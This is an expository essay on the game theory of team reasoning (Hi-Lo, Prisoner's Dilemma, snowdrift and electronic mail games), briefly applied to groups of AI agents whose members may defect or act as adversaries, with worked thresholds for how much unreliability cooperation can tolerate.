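# Team reasoning among AI agents when some counterparts defect or are adversarial

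## What is team reasoning?

In team reasoning, each member of a group works out which combination of everyone's actions would be best for the group, then does her own part of it. In individual reasoning, which economics usually assumes, each person picks whatever is best for her, given what she expects the others to do. Philosophers and economists have developed the theory of team reasoning since the 1960s, mainly to explain how people coordinate and cooperate when individual reasoning gives either no answer or one that leaves everyone worse off.

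The theory may now also apply to AI agents, which are AI systems, today usually language models with tools, that pursue a task over many steps. These agents often work in groups, and some members may have other goals or may be trying to sabotage the task. The group's stability depends on whether its members cooperate, whether they reason as a team, and whether they can resist members who do neither. These are separate properties. An agent can cooperate only to avoid a penalty for defecting, and an agent that reasons as a team member can still be exploited by a counterpart that does not.

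### Two puzzles

A game, in the technical sense, has players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every outcome. The payoff is a number that measures how much the player wants that outcome. A *profile* is a list of actions, one per player. Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Collective Intentions and Team Agency*, define a *Nash equilibrium* as a profile in which each player's action is best for her given the others' actions, so no player can gain by changing her action alone.

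The first puzzle is a game so easy that it hardly looks like one. In Hi-Lo, two players who cannot talk each choose "high" or "low". They gain only if they match, and matching on high is better for both. (The first number in each cell is Player 1's payoff.)

| Hi-Lo | Player 2: high | Player 2: low |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: high** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: low** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Almost everyone who plays this game in an experiment chooses high, but individual reasoning cannot establish that they should. Suppose Player 1 thinks that Player 2 will choose high with probability p. Then high is worth 2p to her and low is worth 1 − p, so she should choose high if p is above one third. To estimate p, she has to predict what Player 2 will do. But Player 2 faces the same problem and has reason to choose high only if she thinks Player 1 is likely enough to choose it, so the reasoning is circular.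 Both (high, high) and (low, low) are Nash equilibria. If each player expects the other to choose low, low is the rational choice for both, and assuming that both are rational and know this about each other does not rule out that expectation.

Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, review several attempts to break the circle. One is to say that a player with no evidence should treat the other's two choices as equally likely, which gives high an expected payoff of 1 and low ½. But the other player can follow the same argument, and she would then choose high for certain, which makes the premise false. Another attempt appeals to the salience of high. People may well find high because it stands out, but a player still needs a reason to do her part in whatever stands out. The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten added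 an axiom that rational players choose the equilibrium that is best for all. They admitted that this was a stopgap, and Harsanyi later gave it up.

The second puzzle, the Prisoner's Dilemma, is much more famous. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game, and Albert Tucker added the story about prison sentences to make it accessible to an audience of psychologists. The game can also be illustrated with two people who fish the same waters. Each can take a moderate catch (cooperate) or a large one (defect). Each gains by taking the large catch, whatever the other does, but if both take it, they deplete the stock.

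| Prisoner's Dilemma | Player 2: cooperate | Player 2: defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: cooperate** | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| **Player 1: defect** | 10, 0 | 6, 6 |

Here individual reasoning gives a definite answer, which is to defect. If the other player cooperates, defecting brings 10 instead of 8, and if she defects, it brings 6 instead of 0. Defecting is better either way, so (defect, defect) is the only Nash equilibrium. Both players then get 6 when they could have had 8. Yet many people cooperate, even in a single anonymous round played for money, and many think cooperating is rational.

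### From "I" to "we"

Both puzzles seem to arise because each player asks "What should I do?" In Hi-Lo that question has no determinate answer, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma it has an unwelcome one. If the players ask "What should we do?" instead, they get an obvious answer in Hi-Lo and at least a credible one in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Several people arrived at this idea separately. David Hodgson used Hi-Lo in 1967 to argue that following the rules that are best for everyone to follow is different from doing whatever has the best consequences in each case. Donald Regan proposed in 1980 that each person ought to cooperate with whoever else is cooperating to produce the best results possible, given how the non-cooperators behave. In 1989 Margaret Gilbert analysed groups formed through joint commitment, and Susan Hurley argued that people should ask whether the individual or some larger group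 ought to act. The economists Robert Sugden, from 1993, and Michael Bacharach, from 1999, made the idea part of game theory. Bacharach's *Beyond Individual Choice*, which Gold and Sugden edited after his death, combined it with an account of how people describe their decisions to themselves.

Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Theories of Team Agency*, set out the common core of these theories as an argument that a single member can work through alone, which they call simple team reasoning. Let S be the group, U a *team payoff function* that gives every outcome a number for how good it is for the group, and A a profile of actions.

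1. I belong to S.
2. Every member of S identifies with S, and this is common knowledge in S.
3. Every member wants U to be as high as possible, and this too is common knowledge.
4. Profile A gives a higher U than any other profile, which is again common knowledge.

Therefore, I should do my part of A.

To *identify* with a group, in this sense, is to think of it as a single agent with a single objective, and of oneself as part of it. Something is *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. An open meeting produces common knowledge because someone announces each premise aloud and everyone present sees the others accept it.

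In Hi-Lo the two players always receive the same payoff, so U can equal that payoff. The profile (high, high) is then uniquely best, and each player concludes unconditionally that she should choose high. With individual reasoning, each can conclude only that she should choose high if the other player does, and this condition makes the argument circular. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, under any U that treats the players alike and ranks joint cooperation highest, each player concludes that she should cooperate.

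The argument yields no conclusion when two profiles tie for best, because premise 4 then fails. A person also cannot use it alongside individual reasoning to reach two verdicts at once, because each presupposes an answer about who is acting. Individual reasoning is the special case in which S has one member. Premises 2 to 4 are also hard to satisfy, since in most real groups it is not common knowledge that everyone identifies with the group. Bacharach's circumspect team reasoning and Sugden's mutually assured team reasoning are two ways of dealing with this problem.

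### Identification and the group's goal

Bacharach thought that identifying with a group is something that happens to a person, like seeing the duck-rabbit drawing as a duck one moment and a rabbit the next. A player is more likely to take the "we" view if she notices that both players would do better if both cooperated, and less likely if she notices that the other player could double-cross her. Hi-Lo has only the first feature and the Prisoner's Dilemma has both, so Bacharach expected identification to be less dependable in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Sugden instead holds that a person decides whether to endorse team reasoning.

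Gold points out in *Team Reasoning* that the two nonetheless agree on how identification can't be settled. Neither thinks a person can decide whether she ought to identify with a group by working out what would serve her ends, because ends always belong to some agent and the question is which agent. Hurley disagreed, arguing that an individual may see that a group can bring about outcomes she prefers to any she could bring about alone. But this gives the individual's preferences the final word without an argument for why they should have it. The theory therefore establishes only that someone who identifies with a group and accepts its goal has good reason to do her part. It does not show that a committed individual reasoner has made an error.

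The group's goal, U, also needs specifying. Bacharach required at least that U rank one outcome above another if it is better for some members and worse for none. This doesn't settle how to rank outcomes when members' interests conflict, so many authors define U as the average of the members' payoffs. The average is convenient, but it assumes that payoffs are comparable between people, and it can be harsh on individual members. *Team Reasoning* (Karpus and Gold, 2016) describes a Prisoner's Dilemma in which joint cooperation pays each player 2, but one player's reward for defecting alone is raised to 5. The average is then highest, at 2.5, when that player defects and the other cooperates and gets nothing. Sugden would not count that outcome as a team's goal, because he thinks team reasoning serves mutual advantage. He requires that every member end up with more than she could have guaranteed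 herself alone.

### A change of agent, not only of payoffs

The game theorist Ken Binmore has called the case for rational cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma "a wrong analysis of the wrong game". He argues that payoffs already include everything a player cares about. If she prefers 10 to 8 and 6 to 0, she will defect, and anyone who supposes otherwise misunderstands what payoffs are. When real people cooperate in games played for money, the sums may look like a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the players' actual payoffs must be different, perhaps because they care about each other or dislike unequal shares. On his view, the analyst should find the right payoffs and then apply ordinary game theory.

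If Binmore is right, team reasoning may just be altruism. Gold and Sugden test this on the table above. Let U be the average of the two payoffs, which is 8 if both cooperate, 6 if both defect, and 5 if one cooperates and the other defects. Suppose each player's own payoff is now U, so that she cares about the pair and not about herself in particular, but she still reasons as an individual.

| Both players maximise the average | Player 2: cooperate | Player 2: defect |
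|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: cooperate** | 8, 8 | 5, 5 |
| **Player 1: defect** | 5, 5 | 6, 6 |

This is a version of Hi-Lo. A player who wants what is best for the pair should still defect if she expects the other to defect, because 6 is better for the pair than 5. So even when both players are entirely unselfish, what each should do depends on what she expects the other to do, and their reasoning is again circular. They avoid this circularity when each treats the two of them as one agent choosing among four profiles, of which (cooperate, cooperate) is the best.

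Gold and Colman model degrees of altruism by having a player put weight λ on her own payoff and 1 − λ on the other player's, so λ = 1 is complete egoism and λ = 0 is complete altruism. In Hi-Lo, λ makes no difference because the two players' payoffs are equal in every cell. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, cooperating is the better reply to a cooperator when λ is below 0.8 (8 against 10λ), and the better reply to a defector when λ is below 0.4 (10 − 10λ against 6). Between those values, each player does best by matching the other's choice, so they face a coordination problem. Below 0.4, they cooperate whatever the other does, without needing team reasoning. Gold and Colman write that even completely self-sacrificing players would defect, but their formula gives the opposite result. A player who counts only the other's payoff compares 8 with 0 if the other cooperates and 10 with 6 if the other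 defects, so she cooperates either way.

Cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma is weak evidence of team reasoning, since strong altruism produces it too. Choosing high in Hi-Lo is better evidence. A dislike of inequality cannot explain that choice, because both players receive the same payoff in every outcome. A wish to repay kindness cannot explain it either, because when both choose low, each is already doing the other as much good as she can, given the other's choice.

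This also strengthens the reply to Binmore. Gold and Sugden accept that payoffs represent what a player wants, and that a player who sees the Prisoner's Dilemma as a problem "for me" should defect. They reject only the assumption that the agent has to be an individual. A player who sees a problem "for us" does not choose by the payoffs in the table. Binmore could answer that he sees no need for group agents, but he would then need another account of why high is the rational choice in Hi-Lo, and changing the payoffs does not supply one.

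### What "reasoning" means here

Two pairs of players may both choose high for different reasons. In the first pair, each player thinks the other is equally likely to choose high or low, so she chooses high because its expected payoff is greater. Only the second pair reasons as a team, because each player identifies with the pair and does her part in the combination of choices that is best for it.

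On Gold's account, team reasoning need not be conscious deliberation. Philosophers often take reasoning to mean that, she observes, but decision theorists and cognitive scientists generally do not. She places team reasoning at what the vision scientist David Marr called the computational level of description, which specifies a system's goal and the logic that leads to its output but leaves open the procedure and the machinery. For example, a cash register and a schoolchild both add, though they use different procedures and machinery. Bacharach likewise did not expect people to be able to name the principles behind their own conclusions, even when those principles are sound.

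On this reading, we can ask whether an AI system uses team reasoning without first settling whether it has a mind. The test is whether "find the profile that maximises U and do your part" describes its choices across many games better than rival descriptions do. Group identification needs a similar reading, because "conceiving of" a group as one agent sounds like a mental act. For this purpose, it is enough that the system chooses as if the group's goal is the one that counts. Gold and Sugden make no metaphysical claims about group agents either; two strangers pushing a car can reason as a team. By the same standard, a language model that writes "we should work together" has not yet shown that it uses team reasoning. Evidence has to come from games in which team reasoning and its rivals lead to different actions.

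### Four kinds of unreliable counterpart

Simple team reasoning requires every member to identify with the group and act accordingly. Members can fall short in quite different ways, and the two games help distinguish these failures.

A *non-team-reasoner* is any participant who does not reason as a member of a team. Such a participant may not harm the other participants. For example, a player who picks high in Hi-Lo because it is the better bet is a non-team-reasoner, but a partner who also picks high still gets the full payoff of 2.

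A *defector*, or free rider, does what is better for her at the group's expense, without wishing the group harm. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, she gets 10 and leaves her partner with 0. In Hi-Lo, she gains nothing by defecting, because if she abandons high while her partner stays there, both lose their 2.

An *adversary* might do that. An adversary aims to make the group fail or to exploit it, and may pose as a loyal member to do so. If she wants failure badly enough, she will promise high and choose low, accepting the loss of 2. Binmore's point about payoffs applies to her because the numbers in the table no longer match what she wants, so a partner who relies on them will misjudge her.

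Finally, a member may identify with the group, accept its goal, and still do the wrong thing. Gold (2014), in *Team reasoning and cooperation*, includes mistakes and weakness of will among the reasons someone who sees that the group's goal bears on her choice may fail to act on it. In Hi-Lo, such a lapse gives both players 0, as sabotage does, so the partner cannot tell which it was from a single round. She may be able to tell over many rounds, because a member who has made a mistake has reason to welcome correction, while an adversary has reason to hide what she did.

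## What should a team reasoner do when others may not reason as a team?

Simple team reasoning requires common knowledge that every member identifies with the group, so it fails if even one member does not. If a group of a hundred has one known free rider, the other ninety-nine cannot use it to decide what to do, however much they would gain by working together.

To compare the proposed repairs, Gold and Sugden distinguish S, the group whose good is at stake, from T, the team, which contains the members of S who identify with S. In simple team reasoning, S and T are the same. The theorists disagree about what the members of T should do when T is smaller than S.

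### Four repairs

Regan's rule of cooperating with whoever else is cooperating rests on what Bacharach called *restricted team reasoning*. It applies when the members of the team T know who is outside it and what those people will do. The members treat the outsiders' actions as fixed and look for the combination of their own actions that maximizes U. Each then does her part. Regan took S to include all people and perhaps all sentient beings, so his cooperators also work for the good of those who refuse to cooperate.

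Gold (2014), in *Team Reasoning, Framing and Cooperation*, reports that Bacharach preferred *circumspect team reasoning* because people seldom know in advance who will refuse. In this account, each member of S reasons as a team with the same independent probability, ω. (If a member identifies with the group with probability v, and someone who identifies reasons as a team with probability p, then ω is pv. Bacharach usually set p to 1.) A team reasoner compares *protocols*, which assign an action to every member of S, knowing that only the members of T will follow them. She picks the protocol with the highest expected U and does her part in it. She has to know ω but not who else is in T. Gold and Sugden compare her to a member of an underground organisation who has met only a few of the others but knows the oath they have all sworn.

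Sugden's *mutually assured team reasoning* is more demanding. A member should do her part only if she has reason to believe that the others identify with the group, accept its objective, and endorse and act on mutually assured team reasoning. The others must have reason to believe the same of their fellow members, and so on. This sounds circular because the rule mentions itself, but Gold and Sugden point out that treaties can work the same way, since a treaty may come into force only when a certain number of states have ratified it. A state that ratifies early is committed but doesn't have to act until enough others ratify. Members can get the assurance they need from public promises or from experience, as when people in a town have generally found that strangers give directions when asked.

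In Gilbert's theory, people form a group through *joint commitment*. When one person asks "Would you like to dance?" and the other accepts, they become what she calls a plural subject, and each has an obligation to act on the commitment. Gilbert thinks this obligation follows from what a commitment is and does not depend on morality or on how much good the dance will do. Provided that they keep their word, S and T coincide, because the people who committed themselves are the group.

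### A partner who will almost certainly defect

These approaches give different answers in a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma from Sugden (2014), in *Team reasoning and intentional cooperation for mutual benefit*.

| Sugden's Dilemma Game | Player 2: cooperate | Player 2: defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: cooperate** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Player 1: defect** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Let U, the average payoff, be 1 if both players cooperate, ½ if only one does, and 0 if neither does, so one cooperator is better for the pair than none. Player 1 identifies with the pair, but she is almost certain that Player 2 does not and will defect.

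If she uses restricted team reasoning and takes his defection as given, she can make U ½ by cooperating or 0 by defecting. She should therefore cooperate, which leaves her 1 worse off and him 2 better off.

Circumspect team reasoning also leads her to cooperate. Suppose ω is 0.05. If she cooperates, U is 1 with probability 0.05 and ½ with probability 0.95, so its expected value is 0.525. If she defects, its expected value is at most 0.025. Her own expected payoff from cooperating is −0.9, whereas defecting would guarantee her at least 0. She would still cooperate if ω were smaller, because in this game her cooperation adds ½ to U whatever he does.

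When a team reasoner has no reason to believe that her counterpart identifies with the pair, mutually assured team reasoning does not require her to cooperate or to defect. She has to decide in some other way, and she will defect if she falls back on individual reasoning.

In Gilbert's theory of joint commitment, what a team reasoner should do depends on whether her counterpart has committed himself. If he never did, they are not a plural subject and she has no obligation. If he gave his word but she expects him to break it, what she should do is less clear. Gold and Sugden can match Gilbert's theory to simple team reasoning only by assuming that people keep their commitments, and Gilbert has no explicit model of collective choice that would show what to do when they don't.

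| Approach | When it calls for action | What Player 1 should do here |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | She knows who is outside the team and what they will do | Cooperate |
| Circumspect | She knows ω | Cooperate |
| Mutually assured | She has reason to believe the others reason likewise | No instruction |
| Joint commitment | The players have committed themselves to each other | Nothing, if he never committed himself |

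The case is hard only because a lone cooperator does the pair some good. But in the fishing example, a lone cooperator lowers the pair's average from 6 to 5, so restricted reasoners would defect against a known defector, and circumspect reasoners would defect if ω were low enough.

Bacharach could accept that some team reasoners will be exploited, since he wanted to explain experiments in which this happens to cooperators. Sugden objects that Bacharach's theory leaves no room for reciprocity. In practice, a team reasoner who takes a free rider's behaviour as fixed also gives him no reason to change it, and he may be free-riding because he knows she will cooperate anyway.

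Mutual assurance protects a team reasoner better, but not completely. Gold writes that Sugden's team reasoners will not risk being "suckered", but this is too strong, because a person can have reason to believe something false. In Sugden's own example, two players have cooperated in every earlier round and so have reason to expect cooperation in the next. An adversary could cooperate for many rounds just to create that expectation. The requirement of assurance therefore protects a team reasoner only against partners she has grounds to distrust.

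Sugden's account can keep a team reasoner from acting with perfectly reliable partners, because it requires beliefs about how they reason as well as about what they will do. Sugden considers a simpler rule, on which a person does her part in a mutually beneficial practice whenever she expects the others to do theirs. A partner who cooperates only to avoid a penalty meets this rule's condition but not Sugden's. He calls the simpler rule an intelligible moral principle but thinks it leaves out the joint intention. He illustrates this with a game of trust in which the first player can send money, which grows, and the second can then share the proceeds or keep them all. A second player who follows the simpler rule will share without asking why the first player sent the money, so it is hard to describe her as repaying trust.

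### Whose good, and who acts

The exploited cooperator acts as a member of T, but she aims to benefit S, which includes the free rider. His gain of 2 therefore counts in favour of her cooperating and outweighs her loss of 1. Restricted and circumspect reasoners take the good of S as their own aim and pursue it with whatever team they have. On Sugden's account, by contrast, a member is ready to do her part in a joint action but need not want to advance the group's objective when others do not reciprocate.

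Sugden's formal rule requires assurance about every member of the group, whereas a treaty can come into force with fewer than all of the states. In a group of a hundred, one known free rider would therefore leave the other ninety-nine with no instruction, just as in simple team reasoning. They can avoid this problem by redefining the group to include only the members they trust.

For example, in Sugden's Snowdrift Game, three drivers, A, B and C, are stuck in the same snowdrift, and each has a shovel. If anyone digs a way out, all three can use it, and each gains 4. The digging costs 6 in total, which the diggers share equally.

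| Number who dig | Payoff to each digger | Payoff to each driver who waits | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | – | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | −2 | 4 | 2 |
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

If C is certain to wait, A and B can treat the situation as a two-player game. If both dig, each gets 1, which is better than the 0 that each can secure by waiting. They can then reason as a team of two for their mutual benefit, knowing that C is free riding. Sugden used this idea in a 1984 theory of reciprocity that he now sees as a forerunner of team reasoning. C still benefits, and A and B each give up 3 instead of the 2 they would have given up with C's help, but neither is worse off than if nobody had dug.

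Restricted team reasoning does less well here if U is the average payoff. The average is 2 whether A digs, B digs or both do, so no plan is uniquely best and the reasoning doesn't settle who should dig. Circumspect team reasoning can break such a tie when each of the three drivers might fail to follow the plan. The average depends only on whether at least one person digs, which is most likely if the plan assigns all three to dig.

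### What should the team aim for?

Player 1's willingness to be exploited also depends on her choice of U. If she ranked lone cooperation below joint defection, even circumspect team reasoning would lead her to defect against a partner who was very unlikely to reason as a team. She can therefore avoid lone cooperation either by requiring assurance or by adopting a goal that does not count it as a gain over joint defection.

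Bacharach did not rule out such sacrifices. He thought group identification might explain why members of nationalist movements are ready to die for their cause. Sugden replies that promoting the collective interest of a team as a single entity is different from promoting the common interests of its members, and he wants a theory of the latter.

His measure starts from each player's *maximin payoff*, the highest payoff she can guarantee herself whatever the others do. A profile is a *mutually beneficial practice* if it meets two conditions. First, every player must get more than her maximin payoff. Second, however we divide the players into two subgroups, each subgroup must benefit from the other's participation. A subgroup benefits if at least one member gets more than the least she could get if the subgroup did its part and the others did anything at all. In the snowdrift, the profile in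 which A and B dig while C waits meets the first condition, because all three get more than 0. It fails the second, because A and B are sure of at least 1 each if they both dig, so they gain nothing from C's participation.

This definition rules out exploitation, but it is too permissive to solve Hi-Lo. If both players choose low, each gets 1, which is more than the 0 she can guarantee, so (low, low) is also a mutually beneficial practice. The practice a team reasoner should follow then depends on which one she has reason to expect. Sugden accepts this because much real cooperation works this way. Drivers who give way according to local custom benefit one another even if traffic engineers could devise a slightly better rule. He also requires only that everyone gain something from a practice, not that it distribute the benefits fairly.

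In *Team Reasoning and a Measure of Mutual Advantage in Games*, Karpus and Radzvilas (2016) propose that a team should seek the outcome with the most mutual advantage. They first rescale each player's payoffs so that her worst outcome counts as 0 and her best as 100. They then measure how much each player gains from an outcome over a baseline, such as her maximin payoff. The mutual advantage is the gain that all players share, so if one player gains 30 points and the other 20, it is 20.

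In Hi-Lo this selects (high, high), which gives a mutual advantage of 100, against 50 for (low, low). It also selects joint cooperation in the lopsided Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, where joint cooperation pays 2 each, joint defection pays 1 each, and one player would get 5 by defecting alone. Joint cooperation raises that player by 20 points and the other by about 33, so the mutual advantage is 20. The average payoff is highest when that player defects alone, but this leaves the cooperator below her baseline, so the team should not choose it.

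The proposal does not require anyone to judge whether one player's gain matters more than another's, but its rescaling assumes that the distance from worst to best is equally large for everyone. If the lone defector's reward were 500 instead of 5, the team would still have to forgo it, unless the players could share it afterwards. A team that maximises the average would take the 500 and might leave one member with nothing. It is hard to see how any single U could avoid both results.

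### Can it be rational to start reasoning as a team?

A person who has accepted one of these rules still needs a reason for accepting it. Bacharach and Sugden both deny that she can find one by asking what would serve her ends, but others have tried to find one that way.

Hurley argues that a person can choose to act as part of a group because doing so serves her own goals. This takes for granted that those goals have priority. Gold considers another reading, in which the goals come from morality and belong to nobody in particular. On that reading, team reasoning is part of a moral theory, as it was for Regan, but many of its proponents want a theory of rational choice.

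The philosopher David Gauthier has long argued that cooperation is rational. In 2013, he contrasted individual maximisation with a form of rationality that gives all the players a single set of directives, each of which assumes that the other players accept theirs. The outcome must be efficient and divide the gains fairly. Gauthier argues that such a principle would be eligible for a society that is a cooperative venture, but he concedes that he has not yet connected this to rational choice. Karpus and Gold doubt that he can. If he starts from individual goals, he has to explain why someone should cooperate when she would do better by defecting. If he instead wants a rational procedure for choosing between "I" and "we", that procedure already presupposes an agent to carry it out. Karpus and Gold cite Nicholas Bardsley's observation that a person who wonders whether *she* should ask "What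 am I to do?" or "What are we to do?" has already taken up the first person singular.

Browne (2018), in *Why Should We Team Reason?*, argues that Hurley's account fails on its own terms because people can get the advantages of coordination and cooperation without becoming team members, and will often do better as individual reasoners. Browne also argues, more generally, that the conditions that would make it rational for a member to use team reasoning make it unnecessary to become a member.

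In Hi-Lo, for example, a player with good grounds to believe that her partner will choose high already has a sufficient individual reason to choose high herself. Without such grounds, choosing high is a gamble. A defender of team reasoning can reply that two individual reasoners who know only that they are both rational have no such grounds, while a player who knows that her partner reasons as a team member has them. On this view, she may be able to do without team reasoning herself only because her partner uses it.

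Team reasoning still makes a difference in the Prisoner's Dilemma when a player is certain that her partner will cooperate, because an individual reasoner would defect anyway. But the payoffs in Sugden's game also support Browne's claim that individuals often do better on their own. A player who defects gets 2 while her trusting partner loses 1, so someone who cares only about her own payoff has no reason to want to be a team reasoner herself.

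Roth (2014) argues in *Team reasoning and shared intention* that if team reasoning is to be fundamentally distinct from individual instrumental reasoning, a team reasoner's belief that the others also reason as a team must be rational without resting on evidence. That would rule out the track records on which Sugden relies. The Prisoner's Dilemma gives some reason to resist this conclusion, because two players with the same evidence about a partner can still reason to opposite actions if one reasons as an individual and the other as a team member.

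If people do not adopt team reasoning because it is rational, something else must determine when they use it. Smerilli (2010), in *We-thinking and vacillation between frames*, notes that Bacharach took ω as given and regarded this as a gap in his theory. In an unpublished 1997 paper, he had allowed that a person might see a problem from both the "I" and the "we" perspectives while deliberating, though not at the same time. He dropped this idea in his later work, where anyone who sees a problem as "ours" is thereby committed to reasoning that way. Smerilli separates noticing a perspective from endorsing it. In her model, the temptation to double-cross and the fear of being double-crossed can make people switch back and forth between perspectives.

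On this view, the same person may reason as a team member at one moment and as an individual the next, so ω is not a fixed share of loyal members. Exploited cooperators may also be less common than circumspect team reasoning suggests. To conclude that she should cooperate, Player 1 has to keep thinking of the pair as "us" while expecting her partner to defect, and that expectation may make her stop thinking that way.

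## How many non-team-reasoners does it take to break cooperation?

How many non-team-reasoners a group can tolerate depends mostly on the task, and in particular on what happens when only some members do their part. Some tasks can still succeed with many non-team-reasoners, while in others a single one spoils the result for everybody. Circumspect team reasoning lets us calculate the limits in terms of ω, the probability that any given member reasons as a team.

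### Two players

Let uC be the value of U when both players of a Prisoner's Dilemma cooperate, uD its value when both defect, and uF its value when one cooperates and the other takes a free ride. Suppose that team reasoners plan to cooperate and that everyone else defects. Then both players cooperate with probability ω², exactly one does with probability 2ω(1 − ω), and neither does with probability (1 − ω)². Gold and Sugden accordingly value the plan at

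ω²uC + 2ω(1 − ω)uF + (1 − ω)²uD.

If team reasoners plan to defect instead, the pair gets uD for certain. When uF is at least as high as uD, a lone cooperator leaves the pair no worse off and a second cooperator makes it better off, so cooperating is the better plan however small ω is. Sugden's dilemma, in which Player 1 cooperates with someone who will almost certainly defect, meets this condition.

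When a lone cooperator leaves the pair worse off than joint defection would, the plan to cooperate is a gamble. Setting its value above uD and solving for ω shows that it is the better plan only if

ω > 2(uD − uF) / (uC + uD − 2uF).

In the fishing example, where the average payoffs uC, uD and uF are 8, 6 and 5, ω has to exceed one half. This threshold is very sensitive to uF, the average payoff when only one player cooperates. If uF were 2, ω would have to exceed 0.8, and if uF were 5.9, ω would only have to exceed about 0.09.

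The threshold of one half is a better guide to a rule that all team reasoners will follow than a threshold based on a player's knowledge that she is a team reasoner herself. Given that she cooperates, her pair gets 8 with probability ω and 5 otherwise, which beats 6 when ω exceeds one third. But this lower threshold counts successful pairs twice, because each has two cooperators in it. Suppose there are 100 pairs and ω is 0.4. On average, 16 pairs contain two team reasoners, 48 contain one and 36 contain none. If all the team reasoners cooperate, the 16 pairs each gain 2 over joint defection and the 48 pairs each lose 1, for a net loss of 16. The average team reasoner still belongs to a pair that gets 6.2, because 32 of the 80 team reasoners are in successful pairs.

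### Larger groups

Two invented examples show how the threshold changes in larger groups. In the first, each of ten people can contribute to a project or play safe. If all ten contribute, each gets 2. Anyone who plays safe gets 1 whatever the others do, and anyone who contributes to a project that fails gets 0. The group wants the highest possible average payoff, and members who do not reason as a team play safe.

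A contributor succeeds only if the other nine contribute too, which happens with probability ω⁹, so she can expect 2ω⁹. Playing safe would give her 1. The other members get 1 either way, so contributing raises the group's average only if 2ω⁹ is more than 1. In a group of n people the condition is

ω > (1/2)^(1/(n − 1)).

The threshold is about 0.926 for ten people and 0.993 for a hundred. In the larger group, a probability of under 1% that any given member will play safe is enough to make the project a bad plan. At the threshold, both groups contain about 0.7 non-team-reasoners on average, so if a project depends on every member, expecting even one non-team-reasoner makes it a bad plan, whatever the group's size. Non-team-reasoners who contribute anyway do not count toward this limit.

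In the second example the project needs only eight of the ten. Contributors to a successful project still get 2, and everything else stays the same.

| | All ten must contribute | Eight of ten must contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success if ω = 0.9 | 35% | 93% |
| Average payoff if ω = 0.9 and team reasoners contribute | 0.80 | 1.80 |
| ω above which contributing is the better plan | 0.926 | 0.714 |

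With ω at 0.9, the group that needs everyone should play safe and take 1 each, while the group with two members to spare can expect nearly twice that by going ahead. A larger group is also more likely to succeed when ω is above the share of members the task requires. At 0.9, a project that needs 80 of 100 people succeeds about 99.9% of the time, whereas one that needs all 100 almost never does. When ω is below the required share, a larger group is less likely to succeed. At 0.75, at least eight of ten people contribute about 53% of the time, but at least 80 of 100 do so only about 15% of the time.

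These figures assume that each member's failure to reason as a team is independent of the others'. If instead all ten members reason as a team or none do, both projects succeed 90% of the time when ω is 0.9. Spare members then don't help, because they fail when everyone else does. Ten AI agents that run on the same language model may be closer to this case than ten strangers are. The figures also assume that failures are random, whereas an adversary can choose where to attack. Designers of fault-tolerant protocols for computer networks plan for both problems when they decide how many spare members a system should have.

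### Doubts about other people's doubts

So far, we have assumed that every team reasoner knows ω and knows that the others know it. In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein described the electronic mail game, in which players who lack this kind of shared certainty fail to cooperate even though they know almost everything relevant about each other.

*Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs* (Strzalecki, 2014) describes two generals whose enemy is equally likely to be strong or weak. A general who stays in camp gets 0. If both attack a weak enemy, each gets 1. A general who attacks a strong enemy, or attacks alone, gets −2, so he should attack only if he thinks the chance of success is above two thirds. General 1 learns whether the enemy is weak. If it is weak, his computer emails General 2's computer, which sends back a confirmation, which the first computer confirms in turn, and so on.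 Each message has a small probability ε of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does. Each general then sees how many messages his own computer sent and decides whether to attack.

Suppose that ε is 0.01 and that dozens of messages get through. Both generals know that the enemy is weak, each knows that the other knows it, and so on for dozens of steps. Individual reasoning still tells them to stay in camp:

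1. If the enemy is strong, General 1 stays in camp.
2. If General 2 receives nothing, he thinks it about 99% likely that the enemy is strong, so he stays in camp.
3. If General 1 knows that the enemy is weak but receives no confirmation, either his message or the reply got lost. The first is slightly more likely, with probability 1/(2 − ε). General 2 has then received nothing and will stay in camp, so General 1 should too.
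4. If General 2 has sent one confirmation and hears nothing more, he faces the same odds about General 1, and the argument repeats for every later message.

Messages are rarely lost, but every exchange ends when one is. A general who gets no reply cannot tell whether his own message or the reply was lost, so he gives each possibility a probability of about one half, however small the chance ε of losing any given message.

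The same argument applies when the doubt is about the other general. Suppose the enemy is certainly weak, but there is a 1% chance that General 1 is a defector who will never attack. Only a loyal General 1 starts the exchange, and one message in a thousand gets lost. If General 2 hears nothing, he thinks it about 91% likely that General 1 is a defector, so he stays in camp. A loyal General 1 who gets no confirmation has to consider that General 2 may have heard nothing, so he stays too, and the same reasoning carries through every later confirmation. A 1% chance of a defector therefore keeps two loyal generals in camp every time.

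Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, show that the result holds however small the initial doubt is, provided that the chance of a message failing is smaller still. Morris (2000), in *Faulty Communication*, found that it also holds with more realistic timing of messages, and with more than two players who meet publicly but never all at once.

Whether coordination fails depends on how the generals reason. Morris and Shin trace the failure to two features that must occur together: each general would rather the other attacked alone than attack alone himself, and neither can commit to a plan before the messages start. Team reasoners can avoid the problem because they share an objective and choose between whole plans. With the payoffs above, their best plan is for General 1 to attack whenever the enemy is weak and for General 2 to attack if he has received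 at least one message. If ε is 0.01, this plan gives the pair an average of 0.49, compared with 0.5 under perfect communication. It requires General 1 to attack even when he hears nothing back, which is a bad risk for him personally, but if he held back, General 2 would attack alone in almost half of those cases.

Removing the conflict of interest is not quite enough to secure cooperation. Morris and Shin consider generals who both suffer when either attacks alone, and find that coordinated attack is then an equilibrium if the enemy is very likely to be weak. But staying in camp is also an equilibrium, so generals who reason individually face a version of Hi-Lo.

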